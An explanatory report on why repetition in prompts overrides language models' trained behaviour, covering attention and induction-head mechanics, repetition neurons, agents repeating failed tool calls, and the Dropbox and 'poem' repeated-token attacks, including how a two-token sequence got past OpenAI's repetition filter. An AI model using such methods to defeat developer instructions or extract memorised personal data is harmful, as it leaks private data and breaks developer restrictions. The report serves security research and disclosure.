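# Why repetition in a prompt can override a language model's trained behaviour

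## How a language model reads a prompt, and what safety training changes

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. Developers train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages, first on a very large amount of text and then on conversations that show how an assistant should behave. The second stage trains a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and answer as an assistant would. This behaviour usually holds, but some prompts (the text that a user or developer gives the model) override it by doing little more than repeating something. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe one such case in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, where models asked to repeat a single word over and over often fail to keep going and output unrelated text instead.

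### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their English–German translation model used a list of about 37,000 tokens.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In the base version of the original 2017 Transformer, a hidden state had 512 numbers and each of the two stacks had six layers. The smallest version of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers.

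In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each neuron in this network adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly the hidden state activates that neuron.

The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this process until the reply is complete. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and its earlier replies as a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking whose turn it is.

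### Attention

At each position *i*, the model multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys settle how much each position draws from each other position. The values are the information that moves. For the kind of model in question here, the calculation is:

```
score:    sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
weight:   aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]
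output:   oᵢ  = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ
```

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer.

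An example with invented numbers shows the attention step for "sat" in the text "the cat sat". Each word is one token, *d* is 4, and multiplying the query of "sat" by the three keys gives 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Query · key | Score (divided by √4) | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| sat | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

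The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or (0.755, 0.335). The model multiplies this vector by one more matrix and adds the result to the hidden state of "sat".

Two properties of this calculation matter for repetition. The first is that the weights always sum to 1. The output is therefore an average of the values, which the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls a convex combination, and a token can gain weight only if others lose it. If the text were "the the cat sat" and both copies of "the" had a score of 2, their combined weight would be 0.799, up from 0.665 for a single "the", while the weight of "cat" would fall from 0.245 to 0.147. The weights must still sum to 1 when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is one common explanation for attention sinks, which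 are positions that receive far more attention than their content warrants.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are an exception. Each head has one extra learned score that belongs to no token, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) likens to a "skip" option. The softmax includes this score, but the model then discards its share and, according to *Heads of Security* (2026), does not scale the remaining weights back up. With an extra score of 1 in the example above, the three words would get 0.534, 0.197 and 0.072, which add up to 0.803 rather than 1.

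The other property is that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so nothing later in a prompt can change an earlier token's hidden state. The model enforces this with a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. For example, "cat" draws only on "the" and "cat". Because "the" comes first, the weight of "the" on itself is 1, whatever its query and key.

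Most systems also put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text, which would add a fourth row to the table. This token has nothing before it, so its attention output never depends on the prompt.

So far, the formula accounts for word order only through the mask. The most common remedy, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If the angle were 10 degrees per position, the fifth and eighth tokens would be 30 degrees apart, and so would the 105th and 108th. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between two tokens. In the usual design, the values are not rotated, so position affects how much a token contributes to the output but not what it contributes. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) point out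 in *RoVE* that two tokens with equal attention weight therefore contribute identically, however far away they are. They propose rotating the values too, and mention that one large model, DeepSeek-V4, already does something equivalent.

### Pretraining and safety training

During pretraining, developers feed the model the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a web forum conversation, and adjust its parameters so that the real continuation becomes more probable. (The parameters are the numbers in the model's matrices. Researchers often call them weights, but they are different from attention weights.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026.

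The result is a base model, which continues documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how a base model becomes a chatbot. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's next turn. They then train it further on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

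Safety training adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set, rather than adding a separate rulebook for the model to consult. A refusal is a run of tokens that has become very probable after a certain kind of prompt. Recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trains its own to apply the company's policies there, but that reasoning also consists of tokens. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Whether or not it is right, training and the prompt both act on the same probabilities.

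The effect of the prompt can be large, and it can run in the safe direction. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, the company sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation, 94.67% of the replies were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website the figure was 99.53%. The parameters were identical, so added text cut the failures from 5.33% to 0.47%. (Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures discouraged the user while still giving too much detail.)

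Companies also use classifiers alongside their models. These are separate programs that can catch harmful exchanges, so a prompt that gets past a model's safety training may still fail against the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves classifiers out of its tests of resistance to attack to measure the model alone.

### What "override" can mean

When people say that a prompt overrides a model's training, they may mean any of four things.

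The model may leave the chat format, so that it stops writing as an assistant and produces text unrelated to the conversation. This text is often merely useless, but it can be harmful depending on what it contains.

The model may also stay an assistant but ignore an instruction, for example by answering in English when asked for French. This becomes a security problem when the instruction comes from a developer and limits what users may do. OpenAI tests whether its models keep following such higher-priority instructions when users try to override them, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 99.99% of cases.

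A model may also give up a correct answer under pressure, which makes what it tells people less reliable. For example, it may name the right capital city, then agree with a user who insists on another. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models because it more often went along with system prompts that asked for false but fairly harmless claims.

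Finally, the model may comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Safety training is meant to prevent this, and a prompt designed to cause it is usually called a jailbreak. The stakes are higher because the model typically has the relevant knowledge, and safety training has only made it unlikely to reveal it.

Evidence that a model fails in one way is not evidence that it will fail in another. For example, a prompt that makes a model produce gibberish shows that its training can fail, but that is far from showing that the model will explain how to make a weapon.

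### Three kinds of repetition

The simplest form of repetition is one token repeated many times. Harmless examples include a row of full stops used as a divider and the word "poem" written fifty times in a row. Such a run makes the prompt longer but adds almost no information.

Repeating a statement differs from repeating a single token because a statement has a meaning and an internal order. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) test a harmless case in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They write a multiple-choice question out twice and ask for one answer. This might help because of the mask. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question, but every token in a second copy can draw on the whole of the first. The second copy improved accuracy, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not, so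 a repeated token and a repeated statement have different effects even in this harmless case.

The remaining kind of repetition is many different examples of one behaviour, which repeat a pattern without necessarily repeating any sentence. Marks and colleagues mention an early method for getting a base model to act as an assistant, in which the prompt began with fourteen sample conversations showing an assistant being helpful. The model continued in the same way with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The same process can override refusals if the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

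*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) provides some direct evidence that similar-looking repetition can have different causes inside a model. The study used Pythia, a family of small research models, and pairs of prompts that led to exactly the same repeating output. One prompt in each pair was ordinary human text, after which the model began repeating a passage. The other already contained that passage twice. Some attention heads contributed in both cases, but others did so in only one, and the model started out far less confident when it was copying from the prompt. The study examined loops in a model's output and did not involve safety training, so it does not explain any of the overrides above, but it is a reason not to assume that one explanation will cover every kind of repetition.

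### Sending the same request many times

A person can also repeat a request by sending it many times, each in a fresh conversation, and keeping the best reply. This works because the software usually draws each token at random, so the replies vary and a rare one eventually turns up. If it always took the most probable token, the same prompt would give essentially the same reply each time.

Programmers make use of this. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a standard software test, with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 56% of them, although the model did not improve between attempts.

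The same arithmetic works against refusals. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *k* independent tries of a prompt as 1 − pᵏ, where *p* is the probability of a safe reply on each try. If *p* is 0.99, the chance over a hundred tries is 63%. Applying the formula to an average *p* can mislead when *p* varies between requests. If every request had a *p* of 0.95, fifty tries would draw an unsafe reply to 92% of them. If instead 5% of requests always drew an unsafe reply and the others never did, the average for a single try would be the same, but fifty tries would still draw unsafe replies to only 5% of requests.

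OpenAI accounts for persistence in one of its tests by giving an attacker *n* attempts and counting the model as successful only if it stays safe in all of them. The attackers also change their approach as they go, so their success doesn't depend only on luck. Repeated sampling takes more draws at the same *p*, whereas repetition inside a prompt can change *p*. A researcher who reports that a repetitive prompt worked therefore also has to give the number of attempts, or readers can't tell how much of the success was due to the prompt.

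## From 2019: repeated text makes itself more likely

Repetition first drew attention as a fault in text generated by language models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts. In one example, which used a more thorough search for the most probable text, the model continued a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

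Ordinary random sampling cut the share of outputs ending in a loop to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the text was more coherent and only 0.36% of outputs ended in a loop.

The model's own probabilities favoured the loops, so the fault did not lie simply in how the software picked tokens. For the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones, the probability rose each time the phrase appeared. Random sampling only makes a model less likely to enter a loop. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained the same way would solve the problem. People avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is rarely what a person would write.

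### How the probability rises

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence 100 times and recorded the probability that a model gave to each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

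A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three groups. As the copies accumulated, the average probability rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster in probability and levelled off after only a few copies. Greedy decoding produces sentences that are probable from the start, which helps explain why it is so prone to loops.

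The model is unlikely to have learned to loop by imitation, because only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeated the previous sentence. Xu and colleagues suggest that it instead learned a shortcut, which was to copy what followed the same words earlier in the text. This is usually a good guess because names and set phrases recur in ordinary documents.

They also tried to train the tendency away. They fine-tuned the model on sentences repeated until they filled its whole input, and penalised it with this loss for each token:

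```
loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ·pₙ₋₁|)
```

Here pₙ is the token's probability in the nth copy and pₙ₋₁ its probability in the copy before. With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the probability halves from one copy to the next. After this training, probabilities fell with repetition instead of rising. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences in the model's output dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%, and its predictions of ordinary text improved slightly.

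Training can therefore reverse the effect, but the length of the training examples mattered. When Xu and colleagues used repetitive examples of only 150 tokens, the probabilities stayed low at first but gradually rose again as the repetition continued.

### Induction heads

The best-known explanation of how a model copies comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. They describe two attention heads in different layers that work together. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the two heads make B more likely after another A. They call the second head an induction head.

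Take the text "the cat sat. the cat", with each word and the full stop as one token. The steps are as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds information about that token to the hidden state. The hidden state of "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "cat". This query matches keys that carry "cat" as the previous token.
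3. Only "sat" has such a key, so most of the attention weight goes there.
4. The value from "sat" raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

| Position | Token | Previous token, added by the earlier head | Matches the query from the final "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | no |
| 2 | cat | the | no |
| 3 | sat | cat | yes |
| 4 | . | sat | no |
| 5 | the | . | no |
| 6 | cat | the | no |

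The pair of heads does not depend on what the words mean, so it can continue a new string of random tokens once the string starts to repeat. Olsson and colleagues use this as their test, counting a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely.

Invented numbers show how more copies could strengthen the effect. Suppose a match has a score of 2 and every other position a score of 0, so that their exponentials are 7.389 and 1. If *n* copies of "the cat sat." come before a final "the cat", the total attention weight on "sat" is:

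```
7.389n / (7.389n + 3n + 2)
```

This gives a weight of 0.596 for one copy, 0.649 for two, 0.668 for three and 0.698 for ten, and the weight never exceeds 0.711. It rises quickly and then levels off, much like the measured probabilities. But a real model combines many heads and layers, and Xu and colleagues did not establish the cause of their curve.

### Evidence that the heads matter

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, in nats, a unit of log-probability. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. The advantage was below 0.15 nats early on, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with a single layer, which cannot chain two heads together,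 showed neither the jump nor induction heads.

Two things that form at the same time may share a cause, so the team also intervened. They changed some models to mix the previous token's key into each token's key, so the earlier head was no longer needed. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team did not run this removal test on its largest models, so the evidence for those is correlational and in some cases comes from only 15 snapshots of training.

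The new ability also caused some errors. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once their induction heads had formed, because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues argue that similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that this looser copying may account for most in-context learning in large models. If so, the mechanism that makes a model repeat a sentence in a loop would also help it continue a series of different examples of one behaviour.

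### What drives a loop

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for the parts of a model that keep a loop going. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with between 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before a repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in the model they plotted, the activity of the top few kept growing as the repetition continued.

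Switching these neurons off reduced the number of texts with loops by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and the output stayed grammatical. Switching them on produced more loops. In one case the model first finished its sentence and then began to copy text from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to encourage copying in general rather than repetition of the last token. But switching on random neurons also caused many loops, which suggests that disturbing a model can be enough to make it repeat itself.

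In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, and they found these features with a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. They scored text from 0 to 1 by how much its words recurred. When GPT-2 small answered questions that ask for a list, amplifying its repetition features in one layer raised the score from 0.37 to 0.72, while amplifying random features left it at 0.37. Suppressing the repetition features lowered the score to 0.19. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, amplification raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62 and suppression lowered it to 0.19.

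The increases are weaker evidence than they look, because Yao and colleagues had picked features that caused repetition when amplified. The decreases are stronger evidence, but they were large only for questions that already produced repetitive answers. On simple factual questions, suppressing the features in that Llama layer lowered the score only from 0.19 to 0.17.

It is less clear how these neurons and features relate to induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads clustered in some of the same layers in one model but did not line up closely in two others. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, found a closer link. In that study, the neurons often came after induction heads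 in the model's computation and amplified their copying signal.

The survey also describes a theory that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, called "induction head toxicity". Many heads normally contribute to a model's scores for the next token. According to the theory, copying causes trouble only when induction heads dominate those scores, so that nearly all the probability goes to the copied token.

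Some heads work against copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied prompts in which one name appears twice and the right continuation is another name, as in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". In fully trained models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it found a head that attended to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's score. Copying developed earlier in training than suppression. A loop may therefore depend on the balance between copying and suppression. A single cause is unlikely, because Mahaut and Franzon found that different heads can sustain identical loops.

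### When an agent repeats a failed call

If copying depends on a balance, a clear message that the copied text was wrong might shift that balance against copying. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this with AI agents, models that act by writing commands for software tools. When one of these commands, called tool calls, fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and an error message to the prompt, and the model tries again.

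Gumaan measured how probable the failed call was before and after this record appeared, using six models trained to follow instructions, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The record made the failed call more likely in every model, by an average of 17.38 nats over the whole call, or about 1.03 nats per token. Among four possible calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

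To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced the error with a note that indicated neither success nor failure. The rise was still 83% as large, so most of it came from the presence of the call itself. In a second test, with faulty Python programs and real error messages, the errors made the models slightly less likely to write the same program again, but having the program in the prompt had a far larger effect.

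Gumaan then varied the record for two of the models. The figures below give the change in the log-probability of the failed call, in nats, compared with the usual record. A positive number means the model became more likely to repeat its mistake.

| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error cut to a category name | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.28 (−0.68 to +0.11) |
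| Error expanded with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 | −0.20 (−0.48 to +0.08) |
| Failed call quoted again in the error | +1.31 | +0.10 | +0.71 (+0.45 to +0.97) |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | +0.16 | −0.02 | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.21) |
| Same call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 | +3.33 (+2.95 to +3.72) |
| Same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 | +4.03 (+3.60 to +4.48) |
| Failed call replaced by a description | −21.68 | −11.05 | −16.37 (−18.00 to −14.76) |

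Rewording the error barely changed how often the models repeated the call, and the instruction had no measurable effect on average. Quoting the call a second time made a repeat more likely, though nearly all of that increase came from SmolLM2. Repeated failures had a larger effect in both models, even though every copy of the call came with a message that it had failed. Only removing the call's exact words made a repeat much less likely.

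Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks on its own with greedy decoding. Of its failed actions, 31% were exact repeats of an earlier failure. With the instruction, the rate was 24%, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. (One passage of the paper describes this as an increase, but the reported rates show a decrease.) The instruction did raise the share of tasks solved from 42% to 58%, for reasons the study did not identify.

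Deleting the failed call from the prompt raised the share of repeats to 80%. The prompt was then the same as before the mistake, so greedy decoding produced the same call again. A model can therefore repeat itself without copying its earlier output from the prompt.

These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and within each model family the effect was weaker in the larger model, so it may be small or absent in the most capable systems. Even so, Gumaan's experiment shows that text in a prompt can directly counteract an instruction in the same prompt, even without an attacker or unusual input.

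### Copying in speech, and its limits

The same feedback appears in models that produce speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In long conversations, these models often repeated themselves, fell silent or spoke gibberish. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the recent output of two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, and counted how often it recurred in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences in both models, and the effect was stronger in PersonaPlex.

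Copying did not explain the gibberish. Both models keep only the most recent part of a conversation in memory, and gibberish began later when the team made this memory longer. The timing of repetition showed no such pattern. Keeping the first entry in memory prevented gibberish in every run, while no other single entry did so reliably. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models depend on this entry because it was always present in training.

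They then combined this fix with a penalty on recently used words. Gibberish disappeared in both models, and the share of conversations with repetition fell from 65% to 0% in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. The two failures thus had different causes and needed different remedies, even though they occurred in the same conversation.

Copying also depends on where in the text the model makes its prediction. In *When More Becomes Less*, Han-yu Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability at two points. Directly after the repeated words, the probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models tested at that point. One clause later, in a new sentence, it typically rose to a peak and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability at this later point was 0.223 after three copies but 0.065 after 30. All 13 models showed some decline from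 the peak when results were averaged across words, so extra copies do not always increase a word's influence on later text.

Copying explains well why a model gets stuck on a sentence, an agent keeps making the same failed call and a voice keeps saying "purple". It also implies that a model asked to repeat one word should become more and more certain to continue. But in 2023, chatbots given that task repeated the word for a while and then abruptly switched to unrelated text.

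## 2023 and 2024: a repeated word makes chatbots abandon their chat behaviour

In April 2023, security engineers at Dropbox, the file-storage company, were testing Dropbox's own AI features, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They found that long runs of the same characters could make the models ignore their instructions. Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023) described the problem that July in *Don't you (forget NLP)*.

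### Instructions that stopped working

In the simplest test, a prompt contained two unrelated questions separated by control characters, which are codes for actions such as backspace. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when there was one control character between them, but only the second when there were 350.

The engineers wondered whether the model was treating the characters as commands to write over the earlier text. But 4,000 copies of another control character had no effect, while 450 copies of the same character spelled out in ordinary symbols were enough. So the character's effect on a screen doesn't seem to matter. Length alone cannot be the cause either, because the 4,000 harmless copies nearly filled the 4,096 tokens that GPT-3.5 could handle at once.

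A second test was closer to a real product. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from a supplied text, to give a fixed "I don't know" reply if the answer was not there, and to ignore any later instructions. The supplied text was one short sentence. The team then put more and more copies of a spelled-out control character before the user's question.

At first, GPT-3.5 correctly gave the "I don't know" reply when asked to name a science-fiction film from 1982. With just under 600 copies in front of the question, it named one. It answered a question about the meaning of life only with more than 2,000 copies. With nearly 4,000, its replies had little to do with the questions. For example, it gave the first 100 digits of pi when asked for the first 100 words of its prompt.

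So the model first stopped following the developer's restrictions, and its answers stopped addressing the user's question only after many more copies. Rewording the instructions did not prevent this. The standard version of GPT-4 resisted, but a version that accepted prompts of up to 32,768 tokens failed in similar ways after more than 10,000 copies.

In October 2023 the Dropbox team worked out that repeating tokens mattered, rather than repeating characters. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report that when they put 16,000 copies of an everyday one-token word between the same two questions, GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second with one short sentence, which it repeated until it ran out of room. One of the words they used is a single token only when a space comes before it, and is three tokens otherwise.

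### Asking ChatGPT to repeat "poem"

Another group had meanwhile found the same weakness by accident. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved very strangely if a prompt contained the word "poem" several times. The group did not understand what it had found until 31 July, when it matched long passages of ChatGPT's output to a public collection of training text. It informed OpenAI on 30 August, allowed the customary 90 days for a fix and published on 28 November, according to its blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Other people noticed the odd behaviour in early August but did not realise that some of the output was training data.

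*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), is about memorisation. Under the paper's definition, a model has memorised a passage from its training data if some prompt makes it output the passage word for word. This matters for privacy when the passage contains, say, someone's phone number. The researchers wanted to know how much memorised text an outsider could extract without already having the training data.

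OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the group needed another way to tell memorised text from text the model had made up.

1. It merged four large public datasets for training language models into a reference corpus of nine terabytes, on the assumption that much of ChatGPT's training data came from the same public web pages.
2. It built an index of the corpus called a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what comes next. A program can then look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.
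3. It counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in the corpus. It left out monotonous text, such as lists of numbers, that could match by chance.

The 50-token threshold is cautious. The researchers compared the datasets with news articles written after the datasets were complete, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that number to set the threshold. The corpus also misses much of the memorised text. When they searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found memorised text in 150, but checking the same outputs against the corpus found it in only 70.

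The researchers first prompted ChatGPT with five random tokens from Wikipedia at a time and let it continue, a method that works on base models. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a memorised passage, compared with about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but has no training as a conversational assistant. ChatGPT therefore looked about 40 times safer.

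Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It did so several hundred times and then switched to other text, much of it nonsense and some of it copied from web pages. They call this switch divergence. This report uses the fuller term repeated-token divergence for a model's switch from its task to unrelated text after a long run of one repeated token.

With this method, roughly 3% of ChatGPT's output was memorised text, about 150 times the rate with the Wikipedia snippets and about three times the rate of the instruct model. The group extracted over 10,000 different memorised passages for about $200 in fees. A revised version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, by Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports 27,171 for the same sum.

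The longest passage was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, program code and the abstract of a research article. The group checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised examples in 16.9% of them. They could not choose what to extract, although asking the model to repeat the word "book" or "poem" tended to produce literature.

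The choice of word made a large difference. Repeating the most effective word tested produced memorised text 164 times as often as repeating one of the least effective, although each was a single token. Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorised text even when it did diverge.

### What chat training had hidden

The low rate in the first test could have meant that ChatGPT had memorised little. To rule this out, Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had produced after diverging and prompted it with each one, leaving off the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75% from the same openings.

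ChatGPT had already produced these passages, so it had certainly memorised them. The instruct model's success suggests that both models learned them in pretraining. Chat training therefore left the text in ChatGPT's parameters but made the model much less likely to produce it in a normal conversation. The group points out in its blog post that standard tests for memorisation would have missed almost all of the memorised text.

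The 2025 version of the paper adds a test without repetition. The researchers used OpenAI's service for customising models to train GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 passages that it had leaked earlier, and gave it random Wikipedia snippets as before. The share of memorised tokens rose from 0.08% to 16.87%, and none of the memorised text came from the 1,000 passages. The same procedure raised the figure for GPT-4 from 0.60% to 11.35%. A small amount of extra training can thus undo the concealment more thoroughly than a repeated word, which suggests that the weakness exists partly because the original training was shallow.

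### Where the repetition breaks down

Nasr and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to keep repeating a word. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so they tested 40 words on the instruct model. After about 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability of another copy fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies.

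A long repetition can also end by chance, because the software draws each token at random. If the probability of another copy were always 99.9%, half of all runs would end within 693 copies. But the measured probability didn't stay constant. It fell sharply, so something in the model's processing must change as the run gets longer.

Copying does not explain the collapse, because an induction head can only favour another copy of the token. The words of two or three tokens behaved as copying would predict. The earlier experiments in which probabilities rose and levelled off do not contradict the collapse, since Wang's, for example, stopped at 30 copies of a word.

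### The first filter, and how Dropbox got around it

OpenAI responded with a filter that rejected prompts containing long repetitions of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood date the filter to around the time the 2023 paper came out, and they found it still rejecting such prompts in early January 2024.

ChatGPT also began warning users that asking it to repeat a word "forever" might breach its terms and content policy, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's written rules did not specifically forbid such requests, as Chakravarti (2023) noted on 6 December in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*.

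The researchers behind the 2023 paper had predicted that a filter would be easy to add but would not fully solve the problem. In their blog post, they use the computer security distinction between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of it. Asking for endless repetition is an exploit. The vulnerabilities are that models memorise training data and can diverge, and a filter on repeated words fixes neither.

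The filter also caught harmless text. In *openAI API Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that OpenAI's speech-recognition program produced long runs of repeated letters when the sound was faint. The filter then rejected the transcript. Another thread, *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History*, describes a user who asks for a word 200 times and gets it. The reply becomes part of the conversation, so the filter rejects the user's next message, whatever it is about. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often this happened.

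In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that they could get past the filter by repeating a sequence of two tokens instead of a single token. GPT-3.5 responded to 2,048 copies of one such sequence with text from the public documentation of a computer program, and GPT-4 responded to 12,000 copies of another with a passage from the Book of Genesis.

Breitenbach and Wood reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed that both cases were training-data extraction, and by 29 January its filter was also blocking repeated sequences of several tokens. It also set a time limit on very long replies, because the two researchers had shown that a short request for endless repetition could occupy its servers for more than ten minutes.

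### Two disagreements between the studies

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that words of more than one token "never" made ChatGPT diverge. The model either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. The 2024 dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, by A. Feder Cooper, one of Nasr's co-authors, instead describes sequences of two or three tokens as "more variable" in causing divergence. Breitenbach and Wood's results show that words of more than one token can cause it.

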